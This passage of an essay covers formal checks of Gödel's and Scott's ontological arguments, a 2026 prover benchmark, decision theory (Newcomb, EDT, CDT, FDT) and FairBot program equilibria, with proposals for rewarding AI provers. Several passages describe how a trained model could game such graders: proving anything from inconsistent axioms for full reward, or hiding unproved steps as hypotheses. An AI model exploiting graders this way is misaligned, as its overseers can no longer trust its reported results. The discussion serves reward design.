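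The proof uses only one of S5's rules for accessibility, symmetry. The modal logic with symmetry alone is called KB, and the one with no accessibility rules is called K. KB is therefore enough for Scott's version, as Benzmüller and Scott confirmed by computer. They also used the model finder Nitpick to show that K is not enough. Its countermodel has two worlds, $w$ and $v$. Each is accessible from itself, and $v$ is accessible from $w$, but $w$ is not accessible from $v$. A God-like being exists at $v$, and nothing exists at $w$. All five axioms hold, and at $w$ a God-like being is possible but not necessary. Accessibility in this model is reflexive and transitive, so S4 is not enough either.

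### Turning modal claims into ordinary logic

The strongest provers for arguments like this work in higher-order logic, which extends first-order logic with the quantifiers "every property" and "some property". These provers don't have $\Box$ and $\Diamond$ built in. Christoph Benzmüller and Lawrence Paulson solved this with a translation, called a shallow embedding, in which a proposition is a function from possible worlds to truth values. "It is raining" is the function that returns "true" for worlds where it is raining and "false" for all others.

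The logical symbols then become operations on such functions. Write $\lambda w$ for "the function that takes a world $w$ and returns" and $wRv$ for "$v$ is accessible from $w$". The code published by Benzmüller and Scott (2025), in *Notes on Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument (Isabelle/HOL dataset)*, includes these definitions:

$$\neg\varphi = \lambda w.\ \neg\varphi(w)$$
$$\varphi \to \psi = \lambda w.\ \varphi(w) \to \psi(w)$$
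$$\Box\varphi = \lambda w.\ \forall v\,(wRv \to \varphi(v))$$
$$\Diamond\varphi = \lambda w.\ \exists v\,(wRv \land \varphi(v))$$

A formula is valid if it returns "true" for every world. A property is a function that takes an individual and returns a proposition, and $P$ takes a property and returns a proposition. Another predicate specifies which individuals exist at which worlds, so users can choose whether "there is" covers all possible individuals or only those that exist at the world in question.

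Take the principle that whatever is true is necessarily possible, $\varphi \to \Box\Diamond\varphi$. Unfolding the definitions gives

$$\forall w\,\bigl(\varphi(w) \to \forall v\,(wRv \to \exists u\,(vRu \land \varphi(u)))\bigr).$$

This formula contains no modal symbols. If $R$ is symmetric, choosing $w$ itself as $u$ makes it true, and an ordinary prover finds this at once. The embedding therefore lets philosophers who work in modal logic use provers, model finders and proof assistants built for other purposes.

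### The contradiction in Gödel's own axioms

Scott's definition of essence begins with "$\varphi x \land$", which requires a thing to have its own essences. Gödel's 1970 manuscript leaves this clause out. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument*, report that nobody noticed this made Gödel's axioms inconsistent until 2013, when the automated prover Leo-II derived a contradiction from them. They then took a long time to understand and verify the prover's output.

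The idea behind it starts with a property that nothing could have, such as being different from oneself. This property necessarily implies every property, because there could never be an exception. Under Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything. For anything to exist necessarily, something at every accessible world would have to be different from itself. In S5 every world is accessible from itself, so nothing could exist necessarily. But necessary existence is positive by Axiom 5, so by the first theorem something could have it.

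The contradiction arises even in the modal logic K. It could be avoided only at a world from which no world is accessible. But there every property necessarily implies every other, so Axiom 2 would make all properties positive, which contradicts Axiom 1.

The omission was easy to miss. The philosopher Robert Adams had noticed that an impossible property would be an essence of everything. He saw that this had undesirable results but did not call the axioms inconsistent. Scott had added the clause because it seemed natural, without knowing that it prevented a contradiction. Some of Gödel's earlier notes contain the clause, so he may have forgotten it in 1970.

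An inconsistent set of axioms implies everything, so a proof assistant would accept a proof from Gödel's original axioms that God exists and another that God doesn't. With the clause restored, Nitpick finds a small model, one world containing one God-like being, which shows that the axioms are consistent. Benzmüller and Scott found a second repair that keeps Gödel's definition of essence but changes what "necessarily implies" means, so that an impossible property no longer implies anything.

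They also tried replacing "positive" with "not positive" throughout the axioms. The same proof then shows that an "Evil-like" being, with every non-positive property, necessarily exists. This being has the same properties as Gödel's God-like being under different labels. Nothing in the axioms ties $P$ to goodness, so whether the proof concerns God depends on how readers interpret $P$.

### Modal collapse

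The consistent axioms have a consequence that many philosophers find unacceptable. Suppose it is raining in Vienna. The proof above showed that every world contains a God-like being. The one in the actual world has the property of being such that it is raining in Vienna, as does everything else. Since being God-like is an essence of this being, every God-like being at every accessible world has that property. There is a God-like being at each of those worlds, so it is raining in Vienna at all of them. The same reasoning works for any truth $q$:

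$$q \to \Box q.$$

Philosophers call this modal collapse, because the difference between what is true and what must be true disappears. Jordan Howard Sobel pointed it out, and Benzmüller and Scott verified it in Isabelle. If any fact could have been otherwise, at least one of the five axioms is false. Benzmüller and Scott suspect that Gödel wanted the collapse.

Several philosophers have changed the axioms to avoid it. C. Anthony Anderson allowed cases where neither a property nor its negation is positive, and defined a God-like being as one whose necessary properties are exactly the positive ones. Being such that it is raining in Vienna is then not positive, so nothing follows about the weather at other worlds. Melvin Fitting applied "positive" to sets of individuals instead of properties. If it is raining, everything has the property of being such that it is raining, so the corresponding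 set contains everything. That set can be positive at another world whether or not it is raining there. Anderson and the logician Petr Hájek disagreed about such revisions. Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo used provers to examine the dispute in *Computer-Assisted Analysis of the Anderson-Hájek Ontological Controversy*.

Piergiorgio Odifreddi and a co-author, Gomes, argued in 2026 that the collapse has a deeper cause in the structure of Gödel's positive properties, which form what mathematicians call an ultrafilter. This means that a property everything has is positive, and one nothing has is not. If two properties are positive, so is having both, and any property implied by a positive one is also positive. Exactly one of any property and its negation is positive. Odifreddi and Gomes claimed that any argument with this structure, and with God as the being that generates the ultrafilter,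 must collapse.

*Demodalising Gödel's God?* (Benzmüller, 2026) refuted this with a model that has two worlds, each accessible from both, and a single individual that exists at both. The positive properties at a world are the properties that the individual has there. They form an ultrafilter at each world, and the individual is God-like at both and exists necessarily. Let $q$ be true at the second world and false at the first. Then $q$ is true but not necessary at the second world, so there is no modal collapse. Nitpick found the original countermodel automatically, and Isabelle's kernel then checked every claim about the model described here.

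The model violates Axiom 4. At the second world, being such that $q$ is positive, but at the first it is not. If the positive properties form an ultrafilter at each world, Axiom 4 and modal collapse are in fact equivalent:

- Suppose Axiom 4 holds and $q$ is true at $w$. Everything at $w$ is such that $q$, so being such that $q$ is positive there. By Axiom 4, it is positive at every accessible world. But it can't be positive where $q$ is false, since nothing has it there. So $q$ is true at every accessible world.
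- Suppose every truth is necessary. If $\varphi$ is positive, "$\varphi$ is positive" is a truth and therefore necessary, which is Axiom 4.

Benzmüller concedes that Odifreddi and Gomes are right if "the ultrafilter" means one that is the same at every world, because Axiom 4 is then part of the structure. They still disagree about what the term should cover. The formal check helped by turning a vague dispute about the source of the collapse into a precise one about whether to accept Axiom 4.

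Some simplified versions keep the conclusion and avoid the collapse.

| Version | Assumptions | Logic needed for necessary existence | Collapse | At most one God-like being |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scott's | Axioms 1 to 5 | KB | Yes | Yes |
| Ultrafilter version | The positive properties form an ultrafilter at each world; Axiom 2; any combination of positive properties is positive | K | No | Yes |
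| Filter version | The properties that all God-like beings have form a filter (an ultrafilter without the last condition) at each world | K | No | No |

The last version is very short because it assumes almost everything it proves. A filter can't contain a property that nothing has. If there were no God-like beings, every property, even an impossible one, would trivially be one that all of them have. So the single assumption already requires a God-like being at every world, and Benzmüller acknowledges that it in effect postulates existence. The ultrafilter version is a little better, but it too builds the first theorem into an assumption. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller leaves the assessment of such simplified versions to theologians and philosophers.

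### The 2026 benchmark

Benzmüller and Scott wrote the 30 files for their study in Isabelle. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, ported them all to Lean, writing the proofs with the help of Anthropic's Claude. To check that the port was faithful, a program compared 548 statements in the two systems and found each pair identical. The port also completed five proofs that Isabelle's provers had reported but its trusted tools could not reconstruct.

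He then turned the statements into a benchmark for automated provers. It contains 294 theorems and 45 other statements, of which the original study had refuted 35 and left ten open. Each problem includes the axioms but not the intermediate theorems, so a prover has to find the whole proof by itself. Six provers, each running on one processor core, attempted the 294 theorems.

| Prover | Proved within 10 seconds | Proved within 60 seconds |
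|---|---|---|
| E | 218 | 220 |
| Leo-II | 218 | 221 |
| Zipperposition | 213 | 215 |
| Vampire | 209 | 219 |
| Leo-III | 177 | 185 |
| cvc5 | 160 | 164 |
| At least one of the six | 227 | 232 |

None of the provers proved any of the other 45 statements within ten seconds. A proof of any of the 35 refuted ones would have revealed an error somewhere. Nitpick found countermodels to all 35 but found none for the ten open ones.

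The figure of 227 slightly overstates the provers' success, because 24 of those theorems follow from Gödel's inconsistent axioms, from which anything follows. Without them, the provers proved 203 of the remaining 270. Giving them six times as much time added only five theorems, and using all ten cores of the machine did no better. Most of the 62 theorems still unproved require a prover to come up with a suitable set of properties. For example, to prove that being God-like is positive when this is not an axiom, the prover has to consider the set of all positive properties.

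The choice of settings affected the number of theorems proved more than time did. Zipperposition proved 213 theorems with its developers' recommended combination of settings and 101 with a single setting. A training grader using only that setting would return "unknown" for more than a hundred theorems that Zipperposition can prove.

### How the ten open statements were settled

The ten open statements concern the two repaired versions of Gödel's own axioms. Four are about whether, in S4, a God-like being that possibly exists must exist necessarily. The other six are about whether, under the second repair, two essences of the same thing must be equivalent or even identical. There are ten because the study posed each question under two or three readings of "there is".

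In a July 2026 talk in Berlin, Benzmüller suggested that current AI systems might help with these questions. *Proofs Without Nominals* (Benzmüller, 2026) reports that proofs of the S4 statements followed within a day. He did not circulate them because they seemed to depend on something the embedding can express but modal logic can't.

In the embedding, any function from worlds to truth values is a proposition. One such function is true at a particular world $w$ and false at all others, so it means "this is world $w$". Logicians call such a proposition a nominal, and Gödel's modal language has none. Nominals make some proofs very easy. For example, suppose every truth is necessary. Since "this is world $w$" is true at $w$, it must be true at every world accessible from $w$, so no other world is accessible from $w$. A proof that uses nominals is correct in the embedding, but its result may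 not be a theorem of the modal logic.

To tell the two apart, Benzmüller wrote a detector that reads a finished proof and flags every term from outside the modal language. It sometimes flags harmless terms too. Every theorem of the original study turned out to have a proof within the modal language, though some proofs had to be rewritten before the detector accepted them.

He then proved all ten open statements without nominals, but in a way that he considers too cheap. Where Scott assumes that being God-like is positive, Gödel derived it from an axiom about combining positive properties, with a footnote that extends the axiom to "any number of summands". Read literally, this includes combining no properties at all. The proof uses that case as follows:

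1. Suppose no God-like being exists at $w$. Let $\chi$ be the property of being such that no God-like being exists.
2. Choose a collection of properties that varies from world to world. Where no God-like being exists, the collection is empty. Elsewhere it contains being God-like and not being God-like.
3. Something has the combination if it has every property in the collection. Where the collection is empty, everything does. Elsewhere nothing does. So the combination is the same as $\chi$ at every world.
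4. At $w$ the collection is empty, so all its members are trivially positive, and the axiom makes $\chi$ positive.
5. At any world where something has $\chi$, nothing is God-like. So $\chi$ necessarily implies not being God-like, which is then positive by Axiom 2.
6. Being God-like is also positive, which contradicts Axiom 1.

So a God-like being exists at every world, and the four S4 statements follow. The argument works even in K, because it assumes nothing about the accessibility relation. A slightly longer proof, also in K, settles the six statements about essences.

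Benzmüller doubts that Gödel's footnote was meant to cover an empty combination, so he restricted the axiom to combinations of at least two different properties. The answers for the first repair can still be proved. Under the second repair, the theorem that a God-like being is possible no longer follows, because there is a countermodel with a single world where nothing exists and the only positive property is one that nothing could have. Benzmüller recovered the theorem by changing the repair so that the ban on impossible properties applies only in the definition of essence. He calls the result a new theory. The literal axiom therefore settles all ten statements. The restricted axiom settles the two about the first repair, but its answers for the other eight apply to a slightly different theory.

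Isabelle and Lean accept both the proofs from the literal axiom and the later ones, so a reward based on their checks would give every proof a 1. A person had to notice that a proof depended on an empty collection and ask whether Gödel would have accepted it.

### Anselm's argument with one premise

Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta had an earlier surprise with a simpler argument. In a 2011 paper they put Anselm's original version into Prover9, an automated prover for first-order logic. Let $g$ be the thing than which nothing greater is conceivable. Their version had three premises:

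1. There is a conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable.
2. Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
3. If $g$ does not exist, something greater than $g$ is conceivable.

The conclusion is that $g$ exists. "There is" in the first premise covers things that are merely conceived as well as things that exist, so this premise is not already a claim that God exists. The second premise ensures that only one thing fits the description.

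Prover9 derived the conclusion from the third premise alone. Suppose $g$ does not exist. Then the premise implies that something conceivable is greater than $g$. In the logic that Oppenheimer and Zalta used, a statement like "something is greater than the so-and-so" can be true only if there is exactly one so-and-so. So exactly one thing fits the description of $g$, and nothing conceivable is greater than a thing that fits it. This is a contradiction, so $g$ exists.

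The simplified argument is valid, but it is doubtful that it assumes less than the original. Its third premise is an "if … then" statement whose "if" part is false if $g$ exists, which makes the premise trivially true. The premise therefore follows from the conclusion as well as implying it, so the two are logically equivalent. The computer scientist John Rushby proposed three formal tests for when a premise begs the question, and found that every formal version of Anselm's argument he examined failed at least one. The philosopher T. Parent objected that being able to conceive of such a being does not make it possible. Oppenheimer and Zalta also did not accept the simplified argument as a proof of God's existence, but they valued it for making clear which premise to dispute.

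### A paradox in the theory of abstract objects

The paradox that Kirchner's work exposed in Zalta's theory depends on the difference between encoding a property and exemplifying it. Sherlock Holmes, for example, encodes the property of being a detective. For any condition on properties, the theory includes an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet that condition.

This leads to a paradox if the theory allows too many properties. Let $K$ be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let $a$ be the abstract object that encodes $K$ and nothing else. If $a$ exemplifies $K$, it encodes some property that it does not exemplify. The only property it encodes is $K$, so it does not exemplify $K$. If $a$ does not exemplify $K$, it encodes a property that it does not exemplify, namely $K$, so it exemplifies $K$.

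Zalta had blocked the paradox by banning "encodes" from the expressions that define new properties. But the ban still allowed "encodes" inside phrases of the form "the object such that …" within those expressions, and Kirchner found that such a phrase could reintroduce $K$. For example, "the object that is identical to $x$ and encodes a property that $x$ does not exemplify" refers to $x$ if $x$ has $K$, and otherwise refers to nothing. If a property that everything has is applied to this phrase, the resulting expression is true of $x$ exactly when $x$ has $K$. Zalta and his collaborators later changed the logic so that an expression for a property no longer guarantees that the property exists.

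### What could earn reward

These cases suggest four kinds of answer that a program could reward. The most obvious is a proof from stated axioms. If the axioms are inconsistent, every answer earns full reward, so a developer should first use a model finder to check that they have a model. For questions about modal logic, the grader also needs something like Benzmüller's detector to catch nominals.

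Countermodels are the second kind. The two-world model above would be easy to grade, since a program can test each axiom at each world. Others are harder to grade. If Gödel's axiom covers only combinations of two properties at a time, the possibility of a God-like being no longer follows. Benzmüller proves this using a model with one world and infinitely many individuals, and also proves that no countermodel with finitely many worlds and individuals exists. Nitpick searches only finite models, so it could not have found this one. A trained model would have to describe the infinite countermodel and prove in Isabelle or Lean that it satisfies the axioms.

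The third and perhaps most useful kind is a detected inconsistency. The answer is a proof of a contradiction, which a kernel can check and which is hard to guess. An inconsistency matters even to people who find the axioms implausible. Deleting a clause from a definition, such as the one missing from Gödel's definition of essence, is an easy way to produce new exercises. A prover or a model finder can then often determine whether the altered axioms are still consistent.

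Fourth, a model could earn extra reward for reaching the same conclusion from fewer or weaker axioms. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, and Benzmüller ran this check on every theorem in the port. But a proof can use axioms that the theorem doesn't need. One early proof that Gödel's axioms are inconsistent assumed that at least one individual exists, only because an automatic step happened to use that assumption. A model that removed it would have made a small improvement. To show that an axiom can't be removed, the model would have to supply a countermodel in which the other axioms hold and the conclusion fails, as the two-world countermodel in K does for symmetry.

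The number of axioms is a bad measure, because anyone can join five axioms with "and" and call the result one axiom. It is safer to fix the axioms and definitions in advance and give the extra reward only if the set of axioms $B$ used in the new proof is a proper subset of the set $A$ used in an earlier one ($B \subsetneq A$). Fixing the definitions also prevents a model from hiding an assumption in one of them.

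A reward for using fewer axioms may still favour the wrong proofs. The possibility of a God-like being follows from Axiom 1 and Gödel's axiom about combinations, taken literally, without Axiom 2. This uses fewer axioms than Gödel intended, but the proof depends on allowing combinations of no properties and of only one. The one-premise version of Anselm's argument has the same weakness. Fewer axioms make an argument easier to examine, but a person still has to judge whether the remaining ones have become harder to believe.

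All of this could be done today, but there are very few problems to do it with. The 2026 benchmark has 339 statements, all about versions of a single argument. TPTP, the standard library of problems for automated provers, has 3,637 problems of the same general type in the release Benzmüller used. Its philosophy family has 19, nearly all from earlier work on Gödel's argument. By comparison, Liu and colleagues trained their smaller model on about 16,000 logic puzzles. The proofs are also public, so a language model may have seen many of the answers.

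Programs could generate many more problems from the existing material. Scott's five axioms have 32 subsets. Combined with four modal logics (K, KB, S4 and S5) and three readings of "there is", they give 384 settings, and asking ten questions in each would give 3,840 problems. Provers and model finders could label many of them automatically. A model trained on these problems would become very good at reasoning about positive properties, but it would practise on the same few definitions. More variety would require translating more arguments into formal language, which specialists have so far done one at a time.

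## What can be computed in decision theory

A decision theory specifies which act is rational given an agent's beliefs and preferences. Once someone has worked through an example, a program can easily produce more exercises by changing the probabilities and payoffs and calculating the new answers. Decision theory therefore avoids the shortage of problems that limits training on Gödel's argument.

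### Expected utility

Most decision theories tell an agent to maximize expected utility. Each possible outcome $x$ of an act has a probability $P(x)$ and a utility $u(x)$, a number that measures how much the agent wants it. The expected utility is the average of the utilities, weighted by the probabilities:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,u(x).$$

If a ticket has a 30% chance of paying 100 dollars and otherwise pays nothing, and utility equals dollars, its expected utility is 30. An agent who maximizes expected utility will buy it for 29 dollars but not for 31.

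The main theories disagree about which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act $a$:

$$V(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid a)\,u(x).$$

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses the probability that each outcome would have if an outside intervention made the agent do $a$. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as $do(a)$:

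$$U(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid do(a))\,u(x).$$

Whatever the act doesn't cause stays as it was.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) explains the difference with a standard example, the smoking lesion. In the usual version, a genetic condition makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Suppose half the population has the condition. Of the people with it, 80% smoke and 50% get cancer, and of the people without it, 20% smoke and 10% get cancer. Smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100.

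A smoker has an 80% chance of having the condition, and so a 42% chance of cancer, compared with 18% for a non-smoker. EDT therefore gives smoking a value of $10 - 42 = -32$ and not smoking a value of $-18$, and recommends not smoking. In the causal calculation, the chance of cancer is 30% whether or not the person smokes, so smoking is worth $-20$ and not smoking $-30$.

EDT's advice looks like a mistake here, since giving up smoking would not remove the condition. Some defenders of EDT reply that the condition presumably causes smoking through a craving. For a person who notices the craving, smoking is no further evidence of the condition. The chance of cancer is then the same for both acts, so EDT recommends smoking too.

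### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a harder case, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one contains 1,000 dollars, and the opaque one contains either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box or take both. Earlier, a predictor examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take only that box. The agent knows these rules, and knows that the predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of those who take both.

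According to EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there:

$$V(\text{one}) = 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 = 990{,}000$$
$$V(\text{two}) = 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000 = 11{,}000.$$

According to CDT, the agent's choice can't change what is already in the box. Let $q$ be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. Then

$$U(\text{one}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q, \qquad U(\text{two}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,q + 1{,}000.$$

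Two boxes win by 1,000 dollars whatever $q$ is.

The theories conflict even when the predictor is barely better than chance. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates that EDT recommends one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05%. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes at an accuracy of 60%. Neal doubts this, and at that accuracy the expected value under EDT is still $600,000 for one box and $401,000 for two.

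Some people reject both theories. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) makes the complaint that neither captures the causal structure of the situation. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares introduced in 2017, treats the agent as choosing the output $f$ of its decision procedure:

$$F(a) = \sum_x P(x \mid do(f = a))\,u(x).$$

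In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor works by modelling the agent's decision procedure, a different output from that procedure would change both the prediction and the act, so functional decision theory (FDT) recommends taking one box. In the smoking lesion problem, the lesion doesn't depend on anyone's decision procedure, so FDT agrees with causal decision theory (CDT).

In Parfit's hitchhiker, functional decision theory (FDT) recommends a different choice from causal and evidential decision theory. A driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will help only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay on reaching town. Once in town, the traveller has nothing more to gain by paying.

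| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion, no noticeable craving | Don't smoke | Smoke | Smoke |
| Newcomb's problem, predictor models the agent | One box | Two boxes | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, already in town | Don't pay | Don't pay | Pay |

### Grading relative to a named theory

For Newcomb's problem, a program could generate questions by choosing the predictor's accuracy and the amounts of money at random and specifying a decision theory. The answer would be the value of each act under that theory, which is harder to guess than whether to take one box or two.

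If a question asks what a rational agent would do without naming a decision theory, a checker can't grade the reply until a developer supplies an answer, which means choosing a theory. DTBench, a set of decision-theory questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues released in 2024, separates capability questions, which have correct answers, from 130 questions that measure attitudes. For the attitude questions, the benchmark records only whether a reply agrees with EDT, CDT, both or neither.

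Even a question that names a theory can be hard to grade, because the story may leave out a probability the theory needs. Neal discusses a fictional game show whose predictor, Cassandra, is right 99% of the time. One contestant takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. Cassandra had asked her only whether she was a graduate student in philosophy, and the contestant knew that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she could work out before choosing that the opaque box was empty. Under EDT, taking one box is then worth nothing and taking both is worth $1,000, so a grader that used 99% in the formula would mark the correct answer wrong.

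A prisoner's dilemma between copies has a similar gap. Each player cooperates or defects. Both get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. CDT recommends defecting, which gains a point whatever the other player does. Many people assume that EDT recommends cooperating with a copy. But *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, points out that this depends on what the agent believes about the probability $p$ of cooperating, which it shares with its copy. If the agent is sure that $p$ is either 0 or 1, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0. If it considers every value of $p$ equally likely, its own cooperation raises the expected value of $p$ only to 2/3, and its defection lowers it to 1/3:

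$$V(\text{cooperate}) = \tfrac{2}{3}(1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(-1) = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad V(\text{defect}) = \tfrac{1}{3}(2) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0) = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

EDT then recommends defecting. A question about what EDT recommends when an agent plays against its copy therefore has a single answer only if it specifies the agent's beliefs about $p$.

FDT is the hardest of the three to grade. Its formula depends on what would be different if a procedure had a different output, but the output of a deterministic procedure is a mathematical fact, like the sum of 7 and 5. An exact copy's output would presumably change too, but other agents may only resemble the agent, a situation *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes as several "approximately you-shaped pieces in the world". Nobody has a general rule for those cases, so whoever writes the question would have to stipulate what depends on what. One of DTBench's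 developers, commenting under the research note, called EDT and CDT better defined than FDT, which the benchmark doesn't cover.

### What representation theorems prove

Perhaps more basic principles could settle which theory is right. A representation theorem shows that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximizing some quantity. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in 1944. It concerns lotteries, which assign a probability to each of a list of prizes. Write $p \succeq q$ for "the agent likes $p$ at least as much as $q$" and $\alpha p + (1-\alpha) r$ for a lottery that gives $p$ with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise gives $r$. The axioms are:

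- **Completeness.** For any $p$ and $q$, either $p \succeq q$ or $q \succeq p$.
- **Transitivity.** If $p \succeq q$ and $q \succeq r$, then $p \succeq r$.
- **Continuity.** If $p$ is better than $q$ and $q$ is better than $r$, then some mixture of $p$ and $r$ is better than $q$ and another is worse.
- **Independence.** Mixing $p$ and $q$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of them the agent prefers.

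It follows that there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Only the zero point and the unit of $u$ are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

The proof constructs $u$ from the agent's choices. Suppose the prizes are a car, a bicycle and nothing, in that order of preference. The car gets a utility of 1, and winning nothing gets a utility of 0. By continuity, the agent considers some chance of winning the car exactly as good as having the bicycle. If that chance is 40%, the bicycle has a utility of 0.4. By independence, the agent doesn't mind if a 40% chance of the car replaces the bicycle in any lottery. Every lottery then reduces to a chance of winning the car, and that chance equals the lottery's expected utility.

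Parsert and Kaliszyk (2018), in *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, checked the result in Isabelle. They proved both directions, that the axioms guarantee a utility function and that every agent who maximizes expected utility satisfies the axioms. The code by Parsert, in *Theory Neumann_Morgenstern_Utility_Theorem*, expresses independence as one equivalence for all $\alpha$ above 0 and up to 1:

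$$p \succeq q \;\leftrightarrow\; \alpha p + (1-\alpha) r \succeq \alpha q + (1-\alpha) r.$$

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives a Lean version that splits independence into two clauses, one for strict preference and one for indifference. Given completeness, this is equivalent to Parsert's axiom. The continuity axiom is mistaken, however, because it assumes only that $p \succeq q \succeq r$ and that $p$ is better than $r$, so it also applies when $q$ is the same lottery as $p$. If $p$ and $q$ are both the car and $r$ is the bicycle, the axiom requires some gamble between the car and the bicycle to be better than the car. But by independence, every such gamble is worse than the car. The axioms therefore hold only for an agent who is indifferent between all lotteries, and for that agent the theorem is trivial.

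A kernel would accept such a proof. Trying to prove the converse, that expected utility maximizers satisfy Li's axioms, would have exposed the mistake, because someone who prefers a car to a bicycle can maximize expected utility but doesn't satisfy the axioms. A developer could also use a model finder to search for an agent that satisfies the axioms and has at least one strict preference, much as Nitpick searched for a model of Gödel's axioms.

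Li, Tsetlin and Wang (2026), in *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action*, formalized theorems about options with several features, such as jobs with a salary and a number of holidays. The aim is to show that an agent values each job at $f(\text{salary}) + g(\text{holidays})$. Their main theorem takes the hardest step as a hypothesis. They disclose this, but Lean's list of axioms doesn't include it, because hypotheses are part of the theorem's statement. A language model rewarded for a short list of axioms could likewise assume any step it couldn't prove.

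Li and colleagues also describe a countermodel which, they say, satisfies the basic axioms but fails a condition called double cancellation. Write $\sim$ for indifference. The condition says that if $(a,z) \sim (c,y)$ and $(c,x) \sim (b,z)$, then $(a,x) \sim (b,y)$. But their countermodel values options by adding $f$ and $g$, and double cancellation holds in every such model. The first two indifferences mean that

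$$f(a) + g(z) = f(c) + g(y), \qquad f(c) + g(x) = f(b) + g(z),$$

and adding these equations gives $f(a) + g(x) = f(b) + g(y)$. The name of the Lean theorem suggests a different result, that the axioms don't guarantee a sufficiently fine scale of values. The kernel checked the formal theorem but not the description of it in the paper.

A correct proof from the axioms does not settle whether rational agents must satisfy them. The economist Maurice Allais described two choices in which many people violate the independence axiom. In the first, they prefer a guaranteed million to a lottery with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, they prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. With payoffs in millions and $u(0) = 0$, the first preference requires $0.11\,u(1) > 0.10\,u(5)$ and the second requires the opposite.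 A program can confirm that no utility function fits both preferences, but it cannot determine whether the people are being irrational or the axiom is wrong.

The theorem also doesn't decide between EDT and CDT, since it starts from lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts. In Newcomb's problem, evidential and causal decision theorists can agree on all four axioms and still disagree about which lottery a one-boxer is choosing. On the evidential view it is a 99% chance of a million, and on the causal view it is a chance of $q$, whatever the value of $q$. Other representation theorems apply to decision theories that include acts. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey developed one for EDT, and James Joyce proved one that also covers CDT.

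### Programs that read each other's code

In some games against copies or near copies, a program can calculate the outcome exactly. Suppose two people play the prisoner's dilemma by submitting programs, and each program can read the other's code before it moves. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither person could gain by submitting a different one. One example is two copies of a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. The copies cooperate with each other, but either would defect against a program with a single extra space.

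In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and others described a more tolerant program, FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove, in a standard formal system of arithmetic, that the other program will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if different people wrote their code. Although each needs a proof about the other, a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 implies that both proofs exist.

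Here $\Box P$ means "$P$ has a proof in the system" and not "necessarily $P$". Löb's theorem says that if the system proves $\Box P \to P$, it also proves $P$. Let $A$ be "the first FairBot cooperates" and $B$ "the second FairBot cooperates". By design,

$$A \leftrightarrow \Box B, \qquad B \leftrightarrow \Box A.$$

Let $C$ be "both cooperate". If $C$ is provable, then so are $A$ and $B$, so both programs cooperate and $C$ is true. This reasoning can take place within the system, so the system proves $\Box C \to C$. By Löb's theorem, it also proves $C$. Each FairBot can then find a proof that the other cooperates.

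The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence about itself, as Gödel's incompleteness theorem does. Assume that the system proves $\Box P \to P$.

1. There is a sentence $L$ that is equivalent to "if $L$ has a proof, then $P$", or $L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to P)$.
2. Suppose $L$ has a proof. Then $\Box L \to P$ has one as well. The system can also verify the proof of $L$, so $\Box L$ has a proof. Together these give a proof of $P$. So $\Box L \to \Box P$.
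3. By the assumption, $\Box P \to P$, so $\Box L \to P$.
4. But $\Box L \to P$ is equivalent to $L$, so $L$ now has a proof. That makes $\Box L$ true, and $P$ follows.

A checker can calculate who cooperates by working out the players' moves at levels 0, 1, 2, and so on, without searching for proofs. At each level, $\Box P$ is true if $P$ is true at every lower level, so at level 0 every statement counts as provable. The moves eventually stop changing from one level to the next, and those final moves are the outcome.

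The table includes DefectBot, which always defects; CooperateBot, which always cooperates; and PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against DefectBot. For the proof about DefectBot, PrudentBot may also assume that arithmetic is consistent, which means ignoring level 0.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
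| FairBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| FairBot and DefectBot | Only FairBot cooperates | Both defect | Both defect |
| PrudentBot and FairBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| PrudentBot and CooperateBot | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Only CooperateBot cooperates |

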